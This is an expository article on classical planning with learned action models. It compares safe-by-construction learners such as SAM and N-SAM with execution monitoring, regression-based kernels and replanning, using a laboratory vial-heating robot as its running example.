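# Safe plans by construction versus execution monitoring and replanning with learned planning models

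## How a plan built on a learned model can fail

In automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program called a planner searches for a sequence of actions that will take an agent from its present situation to a goal. The planner relies on an *action model*, which lists what each action requires and what it changes. People can write action models by hand, but much research aims to learn them from records of past behaviour, and a learned model may be wrong. An agent using a learned model can accept only plans that are guaranteed to succeed, or it can act on the uncertain model, watch for failures and recover from them. How these two policies compare depends on which errors the model contains and on what a failed action does to the world.

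### States, actions and trajectories

*Classical planning* is the simplest version of the problem: one agent, a finite set of facts that it can observe completely, and actions whose results are certain. The usual notation goes back to a technical note by Nilsson and Fikes (1970), *STRIPS*, on a problem solver for a robot that moved about and pushed boxes. A *state* is the set of facts that are true at one moment. An action *a* has *preconditions* pre(*a*), the facts that must hold for the agent to execute it, and *effects*, which come in two kinds: the facts add(*a*) that it makes true and the facts del(*a*) that it makes false. The action is applicable in a state *s* when pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*, and the next state is then

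(*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*).

An action leaves a fact unchanged if the fact is on neither its add list nor its delete list. Nilsson and Fikes adopted this convention so that their program would not have to prove after every robot move that the boxes were still in place. A *plan* is a sequence of actions that ends in a state containing the goal, where each action is applicable in the state produced by the previous one.

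Take a laboratory robot with one full, sealed vial in front of it. The robot can open the vial, heat it and pour it into a flask. The real actions are these:

| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | sealed | open | sealed |
| heat | open, full | hot | – |
| pour | open, full, hot | delivered | full |

The starting state is {sealed, full} and the goal is the single fact *delivered*. Only one plan works: open, heat, pour.

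Nilsson and Fikes distinguished the operator, which the planner applies to a description of the world, from the routine, which moves the robot. A sequence of operators can be correct according to the planner's model and still fail when the routines run, because the operators describe the routines inaccurately. A plan is *sound* if, in the real domain, it executes without failure and reaches the goal.

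*Evaluating Planning Model-Learning Algorithms* (Stern, Lamanna and colleagues, 2025) describes writing accurate operators as slow, error-prone, and a bottleneck for the wider use of planning. The alternative is to learn the model from *trajectories*, which are recorded sequences ⟨s₀, a₁, s₁, …, aₙ, sₙ⟩ of states and the actions taken between them. For instance, a person might steer the robot by hand while a program records the states and actions. The learning algorithm splits each trajectory into triples of state before, action, and state after, and infers the model from them.

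An action's effects are easier to learn from recorded runs than its preconditions. If a fact was false before an action and true after it, the action must have made it true. But a successful run shows only which facts held beforehand, not which of them the action required. Suppose that in every recorded run the robot heated an open vial while the lamp above the bench was on. The records fit a model in which heating requires both an open vial and a lit lamp, but they fit equally well if it requires only one of the two, or neither. Juba, Le and Stern (2021) point out in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* that, when the agent sees every state completely and actions are deterministic, the real model is always among those that fit the records. Plans made with one of the others may fail.

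### Four errors and what they do to a plan

Suppose the learned model lacks the precondition *open* for heating. This *missing precondition* makes the model too permissive. The planner can now find two three-step plans, open–heat–pour and heat–open–pour, and nothing in the model favours the correct one. If the planner returns the second, the robot tries to heat a closed vial and the plan fails at its first step.

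A *superfluous precondition* makes the model too strict. If the learned model requires a lit lamp for heating, but the lamp is off and the robot cannot switch it on, the planner finds no plan, even though open–heat–pour would work. The same error has no effect in a laboratory where the lamp is always on.

An error in an action's effects, such as a *missing effect*, can leave the planner without a plan or give it a plan that fails. If the model omits that heating makes the vial hot, no action in the model produces the heat that pouring needs, and the planner again finds no plan. If instead the model omits that pouring empties the vial, a robot with two flasks to fill may plan to pour twice, and the second pour will fail. A missing effect can also leave the goal unmet even though every action succeeds. If the goal includes a sealed vial at the end and the model omits that opening breaks the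 seal, the robot can open, heat and pour successfully but finish with an unsealed vial.

A *superfluous effect*, one that the model includes but the real action lacks, can also cause failure. If opening the vial also heats it in the model, the planner produces open–pour, and execution stops at the pour because the vial is cold. If heating already delivers the sample in the model, the planner produces open–heat, which runs to the end but leaves the flask empty. If opening empties the vial in the model, the planner finds no plan. These errors usually require bad data, because an algorithm that adds an effect only after the recorded fact changes will not add a false one from noise-free records.

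A learned model can lead to a plan that stops at an action the agent cannot execute, a plan that runs to the end but misses the goal, or no plan. Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025) counted all three in *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*. They trained neural networks on sequences of actions, extracted STRIPS models from the networks and gave the models to a standard planner. In one configuration on the eight-tile sliding puzzle, the planner produced a correct plan for 69% of the problems and a plan containing an inapplicable action for 31%. In one configuration on a block-stacking task with five blocks, it produced a correct plan for 65%, no plan for 34% and a plan containing an inapplicable action for only 2%. The share of plans that ran to the end but missed the goal was close to zero in almost all domains. This is weak evidence that such failures are rare in general,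 because they may have been reduced by the training, which gave the networks information about the facts that held at the end of each sequence.

The symptom of a failure is also fairly weak evidence of its cause. When a plan stops at the pouring step, the model may lack a precondition of pouring, or it may have wrongly predicted the effect of an action several steps earlier.

One might hope that a model which is right almost everywhere would rarely produce bad plans. The benchmark of Stern and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this. They ran four learning algorithms on 20 standard planning domains, with ten trajectories per domain, and scored the learned models both on their predictions and on the plans a planner made with them. Two of the scores need explaining. Precision, for applicability, is the share of cases in which an action really is applicable among those where the model predicts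 that it is. Recall is the share of the really applicable cases that the model recognises. (*Differentiable Learning of Lifted Action Schemas for Classical Planning* (2026), which applies the same pair of scores to predicted next states, links them to plans directly: with precision below 1 a planner may return invalid plans, and with recall below 1 it may miss plans that exist.)

In the domain Childsnack, the algorithm OffLAM learned a model with a precision of 0.92 and perfect recall, but every plan made with that model failed because one action lacked one precondition. In Goldminer, every plan failed even though OffLAM's model had perfect scores for applicability and for effects on the test states. The model was missing one effect that makes a fact false, and that effect had never occurred in the training trajectories.

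A plan built on a learned model can fail partly because the planner searches for a way to the goal rather than sampling situations at random. An error that makes the goal look easier to reach creates a shortcut that exists only in the model. As Stern and colleagues note, the planner can then systematically steer the agent into states that the model gets wrong.

Unnecessary preconditions in a learned model can keep a planner from solving problems, but they can also be harmless. SAM, an algorithm that errs on the side of too many preconditions, never produced a failing plan in the benchmark. However, it solved none of the test problems in Nomystery and TPP and only 10% of them in Elevators, mainly because of unnecessary preconditions. In Goldminer, more than half of the preconditions it learned were absent from the reference model, yet it solved every problem, presumably because the extra conditions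 already held wherever the plans needed them.

### Dead ends and irreversible actions

STRIPS does not define what happens when the robot tries to heat the closed vial, because an action's result is undefined in a state where its preconditions do not hold. The actual outcome depends on the environment, and it differs between two versions of the example.

In version one, the heater has an interlock that keeps it off while a vial is closed. When the robot issues the command, nothing happens. The state is still {sealed, full}, so the robot can still carry out the correct plan.

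In version two, the heater comes on and the vial bursts. The sample is lost and the robot has no other, so no sequence of actions can now make *delivered* true.

The model error and the plan are the same in both versions. After the burst, however, the robot is in a *dead end*, which *A Planning Compilation to Reason about Goal Achievement at Planning Time* (2025) defines as a non-goal state from which the agent can reach no goal state.

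An *irreversible action* does not always lead to a dead end. *Determining ActionReversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* (Faber, Morak and Chrpa, 2021) defines an action as reversible when further actions can undo its effects and restore the original state. By this definition, every step of the correct vial plan is irreversible, because the robot cannot reseal the vial, cool it, or get the liquid back out of the flask, yet these steps lead to the goal. The burst in version two is also irreversible, but it makes the goal unreachable only because there is no second vial. If there were a spare on the rack, the first vial would still be lost for good, but the robot could still reach the goal. Whether a state is a dead end therefore depends on the goal and on what else is available, while an action's reversibility depends only on the actions that could undo it.

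If the agent can reach the goal from some state, a reversible action taken there cannot lead to a dead end, because the agent can undo it and then follow the original route. Hoffmann (2011), in *Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works*, uses this kind of reasoning in a study of 30 benchmark domains to conclude that dead ends cannot arise if the agent can invert every action. Hoffmann also identifies actions that never need to be undone, so an action can be irreversible without leading to a dead end.

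Even a reversible action may have a high cost to undo. Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, measure this cost in an example with a shopping agent. Undoing "add to cart" takes one step of cost 1. If an ordered item has already shipped, undoing the order requires a return at cost 10, then a new search and a new "add to cart", for a total of 12 at best. Since adding to the cart can fail and force another search, the worst-case cost has no upper limit. For an agent that expects to make mistakes, such an action may be nearly as serious as an irreversible one.

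### Guarantee or recovery

*Safety by construction* means acting only on plans that are certain to be sound before the first action. In the form that matters here, the agent plans with a *safe action model*. Juba and colleagues call a learned model M′ safe with respect to the real model M\* if, for every state *s* and action *a*,

pre_M′(*a*) ⊆ *s* implies that pre_M\*(*a*) ⊆ *s* and that *a* produces the same next state under both models.

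This means that whenever the learned model allows an action, the agent can execute it, and the predicted next state is the real one. Plans are therefore sound, because the first action works and leads to the predicted state, so the second works too, and so on up to the goal. A learner can obtain such a model by keeping every fact that the records do not rule out as a precondition. In the vial example, these facts are the open vial and the lit lamp. The robot will then never heat a closed vial, in either version. With the lamp off, it will find no plan even though one exists, which is called a *refusal*. *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models* (Stern and Juba, 2017) introduced the approach for settings where failure has severe consequences or the agent cannot plan again. Its example is a team of nano-robots delivering drugs inside a human body.

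In the *reactive approach*, the agent accepts that its model may be wrong. As it executes its plan, it compares what it observes with what the plan and the model require or predict (*execution monitoring*). When the two disagree, it either changes the existing plan to work from the current state (*plan repair*) or computes a new one from there (*replanning*). It may also correct the model. In version one of the example, the robot sends the command, notices that the vial is still cold, learns that heating a closed vial does not work, and goes on to open–heat–pour. In version two, it notices the burst. Stern and Juba describe failing and then replanning as the pattern in most earlier work, and *Learning Partially Observable Deterministic Action Models* (2014) treats failed attempts as expected for any agent with partial knowledge of its domain.

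### Model errors, chance and outside events

An *unexpected state* is an observed state that differs from the one the model predicted. It can arise because the model is wrong, because the same action in the same state can have different outcomes by chance, or because of an exogenous event, which is a change that the agent did not trigger. *A Survey on Complex Tasks for Goal-Directed Interactive Agents* (2024) gives two examples of exogenous events, a bird hatching from its egg in the simulated environment ScienceWorld and nightfall in Minecraft.

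A robot could find the same broken glass for any of three reasons. It may have heated a closed vial, which always bursts. It may have heated an open vial, which cracks one time in fifty. Or a technician may have knocked the vial off the bench.

The distinction between the first two depends partly on which facts the model can express. *Reasoning about Action and Change* (Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) discusses the action "turn the computer off", after which the computer sometimes stays on. A novice can only model this as chance, but an expert who knows when the computer stays on can model the same action as deterministic, with effects that depend on the state. Similarly, suppose the one vial in fifty that cracks had a hairline fault. If the robot's model has no fact for hairline faults, it can only represent the cracking as chance. Adding that fact to the vocabulary reveals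 that the model was missing a precondition.

These causes of failure call for different remedies. After bad luck, trying the same action again is often sensible. After an outside event, the model of heating may still be good, and the agent only needs a plan from the new state. After a model error, planning again with the same model can produce the same faulty plan, and in version one the robot could keep sending commands to a heater that will not start. A single observation is seldom enough to tell these cases apart. Repeating the action helps, but in version two each repetition uses up a vial.

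A safe action model protects against only one of the three kinds of failure. Juba and colleagues assume that actions are deterministic, that the agent observes the full state, and that only the agent's actions change the state. If a technician reseals the vial after the robot opens it, the robot will heat a closed vial even though its model was safe and its plan was correct.

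## Guaranteeing the plan before acting

Stern and Juba proposed a learner that builds an action model from trajectories in which every action worked. It treats a fact as a precondition of an action if the fact held before every recorded execution of that action. An ordinary classical planner then searches for plans with this model, and it needs no changes because the cautious assumptions are all in the model.

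### The conservative learning rule

Stern and Juba describe a state by variables, each with exactly one value at a time. Five variables are enough for the vial robot: the vial is sealed or open, full or empty, and cold or hot, the sample is delivered or undelivered, and the lamp is on or off. A state in this form also records that something is not yet true, for example that the sample is undelivered, and the guarantee depends on this. The effects of an action *a*, written eff(*a*), are the values it assigns to variables.

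The recorded triples ⟨*s*, *a*, *s*′⟩ of an action limit its real preconditions and effects from both sides:

∅ ⊆ pre(*a*) ⊆ ⋂ *s*

⋃ (*s*′ \ *s*) ⊆ eff(*a*) ⊆ ⋂ *s*′

The union and the intersections run over all triples of the action. The first line holds because a value absent even once when the action worked cannot be a precondition. A value that was present every time may be one, but the action may also have no preconditions, so the lower limit is the empty set. The second line holds because every observed change must be an effect, and every effect must hold after each execution.

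The learner takes the largest possible set of preconditions, ⋂ *s*, and the smallest possible set of effects, ⋃ (*s*′ \ *s*). It leaves out any action that no trajectory contains. It can start with every possible value as a precondition and no effects, then go through the triples once, removing preconditions that did not hold and adding each change as an effect. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024) represents all the models that fit the records and derives both a sound and a complete model from them.

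Suppose the only record is one run of open–heat–pour with the lamp on. Just before heating, the vial was open, full and cold, the sample was undelivered and the lamp was on. All five values become preconditions of heating, although only being open and full are real ones. The robot will therefore never heat a closed vial, but the planner cannot find a plan when the lamp is off. Even the first step is unavailable then, because the robot also opened the vial with the lamp on, which made a lit lamp a precondition of opening too.

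Now an operator steers the robot through the same three actions with the lamp off. The learner intersects the two states that preceded heating, and the lamp drops out:

| Variable | Real precondition of heating | Learned from the first run | Learned from both runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| seal | open | open | open |
| contents | full | full | full |
| temperature | – | cold | cold |
| sample | – | undelivered | undelivered |
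| lamp | – | on | – |

The second run also removes the lamp from the preconditions of opening and pouring, so the planner now finds the plan open–heat–pour whether the lamp is on or off. Heating still has two unnecessary preconditions, but both hold whenever the robot has a fresh vial to heat, so they cause no problems here.

### Why every plan is sound

When a safe action model allows an action in a state, the agent must be able to execute it there, and the action must lead to the state the model predicts. The first condition holds because the real preconditions are a subset of the learned ones, so any state that satisfies the learned preconditions also satisfies the real ones.

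The second takes more work, because the learned effects may be incomplete. For example, the heater's circuit might also switch on the lamp, but the learned model would lack this effect if the lamp was already on in the only observed run. To see why the prediction is still right, let *v* be the real value of any variable after the action.

- If the learned model contains an effect on this variable, the effect is real, because the learner only adds changes that it has observed. Both models give *v*.
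- If neither the learned nor the real action affects the variable, it keeps its old value in both models.
- If the real action sets the variable to *v* but the learned model has no such effect, the variable had the value *v* after every recorded execution. It must also have had that value before each one, or the learner would have recorded a change. So *v* is a learned precondition. The model allows the action only where the variable already has the value *v*, and there the missing effect changes nothing.

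In the example, the robot may heat the vial only when the lamp is already on, so the prediction is still correct if the heater switches the lamp on. Since each action works and leads to the predicted state, every plan the planner finds is sound.

The last step of the proof also explains why the learner keeps negative preconditions, which require a fact to be false. In Goldminer, where OffLAM's model lacked an effect that makes a fact false, the conservative learner would have required that fact to be false beforehand. But these preconditions can be a heavy burden. *Learning Numeric Planning Domain Models From Positive Observations* (Watted, Mordoch and Stern, 2026) reports that in Driverlog, a delivery domain, the learner gave the truck-driving action six extra negative preconditions and the walking action three. The paper's own algorithm deletes all negative preconditions, which gives up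 the guarantee in some domains.

Juba and colleagues prove that no learner can keep the guarantee and refuse less often, given the same trajectories and assumptions. For example, a learner that dropped the lamp condition after the first run would lose the guarantee. One of the models that fit that run requires a lit lamp, and if that model is the true one, the more permissive learner will produce plans that fail.

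SAM, the algorithm that Juba and colleagues built on the 2017 learner, makes stronger assumptions instead of requiring more data. It works with *lifted* actions, which have parameters, as in load(package, truck, place), and the same preconditions for all packages, trucks and places. The 2017 learner treats driving from A to B and driving from B to C as unrelated actions, whereas SAM pools the evidence from both. SAM also considers only facts about the objects that an action names. Driving does not name a package, so a package's location can never become a precondition of driving. In the paper's logistics example, a single trajectory with two drives is enough to learn the action exactly. If the assumption about named objects is false, however, the model can be unsafe. For example, if heating depended on a lamp that is not among its parameters, SAM would miss that precondition.

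### How many trajectories are enough

Soundness does not depend on the amount of data. With no trajectories, the learned model contains no actions, so the planner can return only an empty plan and never a bad one. With more trajectories, the planner can find plans for more problems.

Stern and Juba calculate how many are enough. They assume that each trajectory, together with its starting state and goal, is an independent draw from some fixed distribution, and that future problems come from the same distribution. It is then sufficient to have

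*m* ≥ ((2 ln *d*) · |*A*| / ε) · (|*X*| + log₂(2|*A*| / δ))

trajectories. Here |*A*| is the number of actions, |*X*| the number of variables, and *d* the largest number of values that any variable can take. ε is the share of solvable problems that the planner may refuse. δ is the probability that the trajectories happen to be so unrepresentative that it refuses more than that. Neither symbol stands for a risk of failure during execution.

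Stern and Juba illustrate their learner with one truck, one package and three locations. The truck can make six different drives, and it can pick up or unload the package at each location, which makes 12 actions. There are two variables: the truck's position, with three values, and the package's, with four because the package can also be on the truck. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives

(2 × 1.386 × 12 / 0.1) × (2 + log₂ 480) ≈ 332.7 × 10.9 ≈ 3,600 trajectories.

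This is a lot for a toy problem. The number comes from limiting two causes of failure to ε/2 each. The planner can refuse a solvable problem because the solution needs an action that no trajectory contained, or because the learned preconditions of a familiar action are still too strict. For the first cause, actions that appear in less than a fraction ε/(2|*A*|) of trajectories can be ignored, since together they spoil at most ε/2 of the problems. A more common action stays unseen with probability at most (1 − ε/(2|*A*|))^*m*, which shrinks exponentially as *m* grows. For the second, if a set of preconditions would block more than ε/2 of new trajectories, each recorded trajectory had at least that chance of showing that the set is too strict, so the set survives with probability at most (1 − ε/2)^*m*. There are finitely many such sets, so with enough trajectories it is unlikely that any of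 them survives. Worked out separately for the truck, these two conditions need only about 1,500 trajectories. The published formula gives a larger number because it covers both with one looser expression.

The number is sufficient but not necessary. For their lifted learner, Juba and colleagues calculate a bound of 324 trajectories in a similar logistics example, with ε and δ both at 0.05. In experiments on twelve domains from planning competitions, they gave SAM trajectories until its model was equivalent to the real one. One trajectory was enough in eleven domains, and Parking took two. The bound is higher because it has to hold for the worst possible distribution, while a typical trajectory contains many actions in varied states. In *Safe Learning of Multi-Agent Action Models from Concurrent Joint Action Observations* (2026), Mordoch, Karat and colleagues prove a lower bound implying that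 SAM's sample complexity, the number of trajectories it needs, is optimal for a single agent. Still, one or two trajectories are not enough in every domain, since SAM solved no problems in Nomystery and TPP even with ten.

Users of the bound are probably most likely to violate its assumption about the distribution. Suppose all the trajectories come from the day shift, when the lamp is always on. Even with thousands more of them, the lamp will stay in the learned preconditions, and the planner will refuse every task on the night shift. Its plans remain sound, because the soundness proof does not depend on the distribution, but the bound on refusals no longer applies. The same problem arises if the people or programs that produced the trajectories could solve only the easier problems. Stern and Juba note that the bound then covers only problems that this source could have solved.

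### What refusals cost

A refusal does not show that a problem has no solution. Let μ be the share of all problems that are solvable, and suppose the planner refuses a share ε of those. Among its refusals, the share that had a solution after all is

εμ / (1 − (1 − ε)μ).

If 90% of problems are solvable and the planner refuses one in ten of the solvable ones, 47% of its refusals are mistaken. Reducing that share to 5% requires an ε of about 0.006, which raises the bound for the truck to about 62,000 trajectories.

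Some of the best recent measurements come from numeric planning, where states contain quantities such as fuel or distance. *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (Mordoch, Shperberg and colleagues, 2023) extended SAM to this setting with an algorithm called N-SAM. For each action, N-SAM takes the numeric values recorded before successful executions and computes their convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all. With one quantity this is an interval, so if the robot has heated vials containing 20 to 80 millilitres, the model allows heating only in that range. The original N-SAM also left an action out of the model until it had seen the action work in at least *n* + 1 sufficiently different states, where *n* is the number of variables. A later version allows the action after a single observation, at least in some states, and is still safe.

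Watted and colleagues tested N-SAM on eight numeric domains. The table gives the share of test problems for which the planner found a valid plan within ten minutes:

| Domain | 10 trajectories | 50 trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Sailing | 85% | 97% |
| Farmland | 83% | 95% |
| Counters | 7% | 80% |
| Depots | 27% | 66% |
| Driverlog | 47% | 57% |
| Rovers | 19% | 49% |
| Minecraft | 4% | 12% |
| Satellite | 3% | 6% |

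The missing share may include timeouts as well as refusals, though the user gets no plan in either case. In Satellite, the learned model contained about 3,300 numeric preconditions on average, which slows planning.

The value of this caution varies greatly between domains, as a comparison with PlanMiner, a numeric learner without a safety guarantee, shows. After 50 trajectories, PlanMiner's models led to valid plans for 91% of the Satellite problems and to no invalid plans, so the conservative learner gave up a lot there to prevent failures that PlanMiner did not produce. In Sailing, all of PlanMiner's plans were invalid, while N-SAM solved 97% of the problems.

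When preconditions are numeric, more data may not help at all. Watted and colleagues describe a case in which an action requires *x* ≥ *y* and all the states where the agent uses it lie on an arc of a circle. A new point on the arc always lies outside the convex hull of the earlier ones, so N-SAM keeps rejecting new states however many it has been trained on. Stern and Juba's bound can therefore have no general counterpart for numeric preconditions.

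### What the guarantee rests on

The soundness proof assumes that actions are deterministic, that the trajectories record every state completely and correctly, and that the agent acts in the same domain the trajectories came from. Later SAM-family algorithms have relaxed some of these assumptions.

Juba and Stern (2022), in *Learning Probably Approximately Complete and Safe Action Models for Stochastic Worlds*, learn intervals that are guaranteed, with high probability, to contain the true probabilities of an action's outcomes. Deng and Juba (2026), in *Stochastic Safe Action Model Learning*, drop an earlier assumption that an action's effects on different attributes are independent, which matters when several facts change together, as when a vial bursts. Their algorithm handles actions with a small number of possible outcomes, and permits an action only in states where the learned model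 of it is accurate. "Safe" is a weaker guarantee for stochastic actions than for deterministic ones. If an open vial cracks one time in fifty, an accurate model includes the crack, but the robot will still lose some vials.

*Complete observation.* *Learning Safe Action Models with Partial Observability* (Le, Juba and Stern, 2024) allows some values to be missing from the records. Its simpler algorithm uses a fact only when the records show its value both before and after the action. Knowing that the fact was false beforehand proves that the action does not require it to be true, but if its value afterwards is unknown, the action might have made it true, and a model that dropped the precondition could then predict the wrong state. If each value is missing half the time, independently, both values are available only a quarter of the time, and the bound on the number of trajectories needed is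 four times as large. If a fact is never visible, no safe model can allow any action, because any action might require that fact to be true or require it to be false.

The conservative rule depends on correct records, and a single error can make the model permanently unsafe. If a faulty sensor reports a vial as sealed just before the robot successfully heats it, the learner deletes "open" from the preconditions of heating. It never restores a deleted precondition, so more good data can't repair the model. Juba and colleagues expect that the method can handle random errors that affect all facts at the same rate or at known rates, but the model would then be safe only with high probability. Le and colleagues still assume that every recorded value is correct, as do Watted and colleagues in 2026. In numeric planning, rounding errors can make a plan invalid even when the records are correct. In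 Minecraft, planners using N-SAM's supposedly safe model produced invalid plans for 13% of the test problems because small numerical errors in the planners accumulated.

The guarantee assumes that the domain does not change, because a safe model is defined relative to one real model. If someone replaces the heater with a type that also needs a closed lid, the old trajectories describe a different action and the guarantee no longer holds. The guarantee also assumes that nobody else changes the state. Mordoch, Karat and colleagues relax this second assumption for several agents that act at the same time under one central controller, provided that their actions do not interfere with each other. This does not cover the technician who reseals a vial.

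Safe models can also be harder to learn when actions have *conditional effects*, which occur only in some states. *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (Mordoch, Scala and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a flu medicine that causes an allergic reaction in patients with a rare blood type. The paper proves that learning a useful safe model of such actions can take exponentially many samples. Its algorithm avoids this if a person specifies in advance how many facts a condition can involve.

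### Why the agent cannot explore

A robot with a safe but overly strict model cannot improve it by carrying out its own plans and learning from the new trajectories. Each action takes place in a state that contains all of the action's learned preconditions, so intersecting them with that state removes nothing. The effects are exactly as predicted, so there are none to add.

Someone has to heat a vial with the lamp off to find out that this works, but the model forbids the robot from trying it. The robot also can't tell which experiments are harmless. After the first run, its only record of heating has both the vial open and the lamp lit, so it can't tell which condition matters. Heating with the lamp off would teach it something useful, but heating with the vial closed might burst the vial. Stern and Juba accept this limit, so all new permissions must come from outside, for example from a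 human operator.

A failed experiment would not even help to loosen the model. It shows that the action requires at least one of the missing facts, which raises the lower limit on the preconditions, but the conservative learner works with the upper limit. Mordoch, Benyamin and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning of Numeric Action Models for Planning*, likewise prove that for numeric preconditions made up of linear inequalities, the convex hull of the successes is still the most permissive precondition certain to be safe, even when the agent knows about failures. Only successful experiments can widen the safe model, and the agent cannot know in advance which will succeed. Because their algorithm is meant to learn by acting, they treat potentially unsafe actions as unavoidable and give the agent a second, optimistic model that allows such actions.

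## Detecting failure while the plan runs

An agent that tries actions it is unsure about has to notice when one fails. An execution monitor can run three checks. A *precondition check* tests, just before an action, whether the action's preconditions hold in the observed state. An *effect check* tests, just after the action, whether it changed the world as the model predicted. A *whole-plan check* tests whether the remaining actions would still lead from the observed state to the goal.

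Checking an action's preconditions and effects only requires looking up that action in the model. *An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (2014) describes a planning system, SIADEX, that makes both checks around every action. Checking the whole plan takes more computation. The obvious method is to simulate the rest of the plan whenever something changes. An older method does most of the computation before the robot moves.

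### Working backwards from the goal

Let the plan be *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ, and let *K*ᵢ be the set of facts that must hold just before *a*ᵢ so that the rest of the plan runs and reaches the goal. After the last action only the goal has to hold, so *K*ₙ₊₁ is the goal itself. Each earlier condition follows from the next one:

*K*ᵢ = pre(*a*ᵢ) ∪ (*K*ᵢ₊₁ \ add(*a*ᵢ))

The agent needs the preconditions of *a*ᵢ, plus everything that the later actions need and *a*ᵢ does not supply. If *a*ᵢ makes a fact in *K*ᵢ₊₁ false, the rest of the plan cannot work from any state. Planning researchers call this backward step *regression*. For the plan open–heat–pour it gives:

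- after pouring, *K*₄ = {delivered}
- before pouring, *K*₃ = {open, full, hot}
- before heating, *K*₂ = {open, full}, because heating supplies *hot*
- before opening, *K*₁ = {sealed, full}, because opening supplies *open*

Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, introduced these conditions in PLANEX, the program that carried out STRIPS plans on a wheeled robot. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, stored them in a *triangle table*, which shows where each needed fact comes from. This is the table for the vial plan, without the facts that nothing later needs:

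| | From the start | From opening | From heating | From pouring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed to open | sealed | | | |
| Needed to heat | full | open | | |
| Needed to pour | full | open | hot | |
| Needed for the goal | – | – | – | delivered |

The condition for an action consists of the facts in its row and all the rows below it, counting only the columns for the start and for earlier actions. For heating, these facts are *full* and *open*, which lie in the rectangle where the bottom three rows meet the two leftmost columns of facts. Fikes and colleagues call such a rectangle a *kernel*.

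After every action, PLANEX tests the kernels against the observed state, starting with the goal and working backwards. It executes the action that follows the first kernel that holds. If the vial is already hot after the robot opens it, *K*₃ holds and the robot goes straight to pouring. If the heater did not start, *K*₂ still holds and the robot tries again to heat the vial. If a technician has resealed the vial, only *K*₁ holds, so the robot opens it again. If someone has emptied the vial, no kernel holds and PLANEX calls the planner.

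Fikes gives a longer example in which the robot has to push three boxes together. Its map has one box in the wrong place, omits another and shows a closed door as open. The robot bumps into the unknown box, adds it to the map and tries again. It then finds that two of the boxes are already together and skips the step that would have joined them. When it reaches the closed door, no kernel holds, so it needs a new plan. All three errors are in the robot's description of the current state, while its descriptions of its actions are correct.

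*Monitoring Plan Optimality During Execution* (Fritz and McIlraith, 2007) proves that this procedure continues a plan exactly when some remaining part of it is still valid, meaning that, according to the model, its actions will run and reach the goal.

How often a plan remains usable after an unexpected change depends heavily on the domain. In *Logical Regression for Planning with Axioms*, Little and Muise (2026) changed one randomly chosen variable at a random point in a plan and tested whether any of the precomputed conditions still held. On the smallest problem in each of eight domains, the plan remained usable between 0.25% and 72% of the time, with the lowest rate in the puzzle Sokoban and the highest in a power-network domain. On the largest problems, the range was 0.2% to 48%. Only two of these sixteen figures are above 50%, although Little and Muise conclude that the monitor avoided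 replanning roughly half the time.

### When each check notices a problem

Suppose a supplier delivers a vial that is sealed but empty, and the robot's camera can see that it is empty. Opening requires only a sealed vial, so the precondition check passes. The vial opens as predicted, so the effect check passes too. The robot notices the problem only when it checks the preconditions of heating, after breaking a seal it cannot restore. A whole-plan check stops the robot before the first step, because *K*₁ contains *full*.

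An effect check runs after an action, so it cannot prevent damage from that action. If heating a closed vial makes it burst, the check can only detect the broken glass. It can, however, prevent damage from the next action. If the opening tool slips and the vial stays sealed, an effect check after opening detects this before the robot turns on the heater. A precondition check just before heating would detect the same problem, and would also detect a vial that a technician had resealed in the meantime.

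Some monitors also watch an action while it is running. *Model-Based AI planning and Execution Systems for Robotics* (2025) describes systems that can halt an action when it is stuck, failing or taking too long. This helps if damage builds up slowly, as when a vial overheats, but not if the glass bursts suddenly.

Even with a correct model, precondition checks miss any mistake that leaves every action executable. *HelpMeOut* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on simulated household tasks in which a person makes mistakes, such as never stirring the coffee. A monitor that checked only preconditions raised an alarm in fewer than 5% of the episodes with mistakes. The rate is low partly because the benchmark leaves out mistakes that make a later action impossible, such as failing to fill the kettle before pouring from it.

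A second monitor in the same benchmark was given the goal and a planner. When the person declared the task finished, it could identify unfinished tasks without false alarms. But during the task it compared the person's actions with its own plan, and it raised an alarm in 62% of the episodes in which the person made no mistake. Correct executions are often longer than necessary. A robot that monitors itself has access to the plan it is following, so it should have fewer such false alarms. Regression also helps, since it ignores any deviation that doesn't stop the remaining actions from working.

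### The monitor shares the planner's errors

The monitors discussed so far have a correct action model. When the model is learned, the planner and the monitor usually both take their expectations from it, so an error that produces a bad plan can also keep the monitor from detecting the problem. Fikes states that a true kernel guarantees success only if the actions have the effects in their descriptions.

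Suppose the learned model lacks the precondition *open* for heating, and the planner returns the plan heat, open, pour. Before the first step, the precondition check tests only whether the vial is full, so it passes. The whole-plan check also passes, because regression through this plan with the faulty model gives *K*₁ = {sealed, full}, which is the starting state. The vial is then heated while sealed, and in the version of the example without an interlock, it bursts.

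The interlock prevents the heater from starting, and the effect check finds a cold vial. But the state is still {sealed, full}, so *K*₁ still holds and PLANEX tries to heat the vial again. Fritz (2005) notes in *Execution Monitoring* that PLANEX can loop forever in this way when the model includes an effect that the action does not have.

People who write models by hand face a version of this problem. Fritz traces it to what John McCarthy in 1977 called the *qualification problem*, which is that nobody can list every condition an action needs to work. In a learned model, which conditions are missing depends on what was in the training data.

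A superfluous precondition causes false alarms instead. If the model requires a lit lamp for heating and the bulb fails after the robot has opened the vial, the monitor stops a plan that would have worked. A safe action model tends to contain many such preconditions, so a monitor that uses this kind of model will probably raise many false alarms. However, any action that passes its precondition check will work if the agent observes the state correctly and nothing changes before it acts. Such a monitor would stop the robot from heating a vial that a technician had resealed, which a safe plan cannot do without monitoring.

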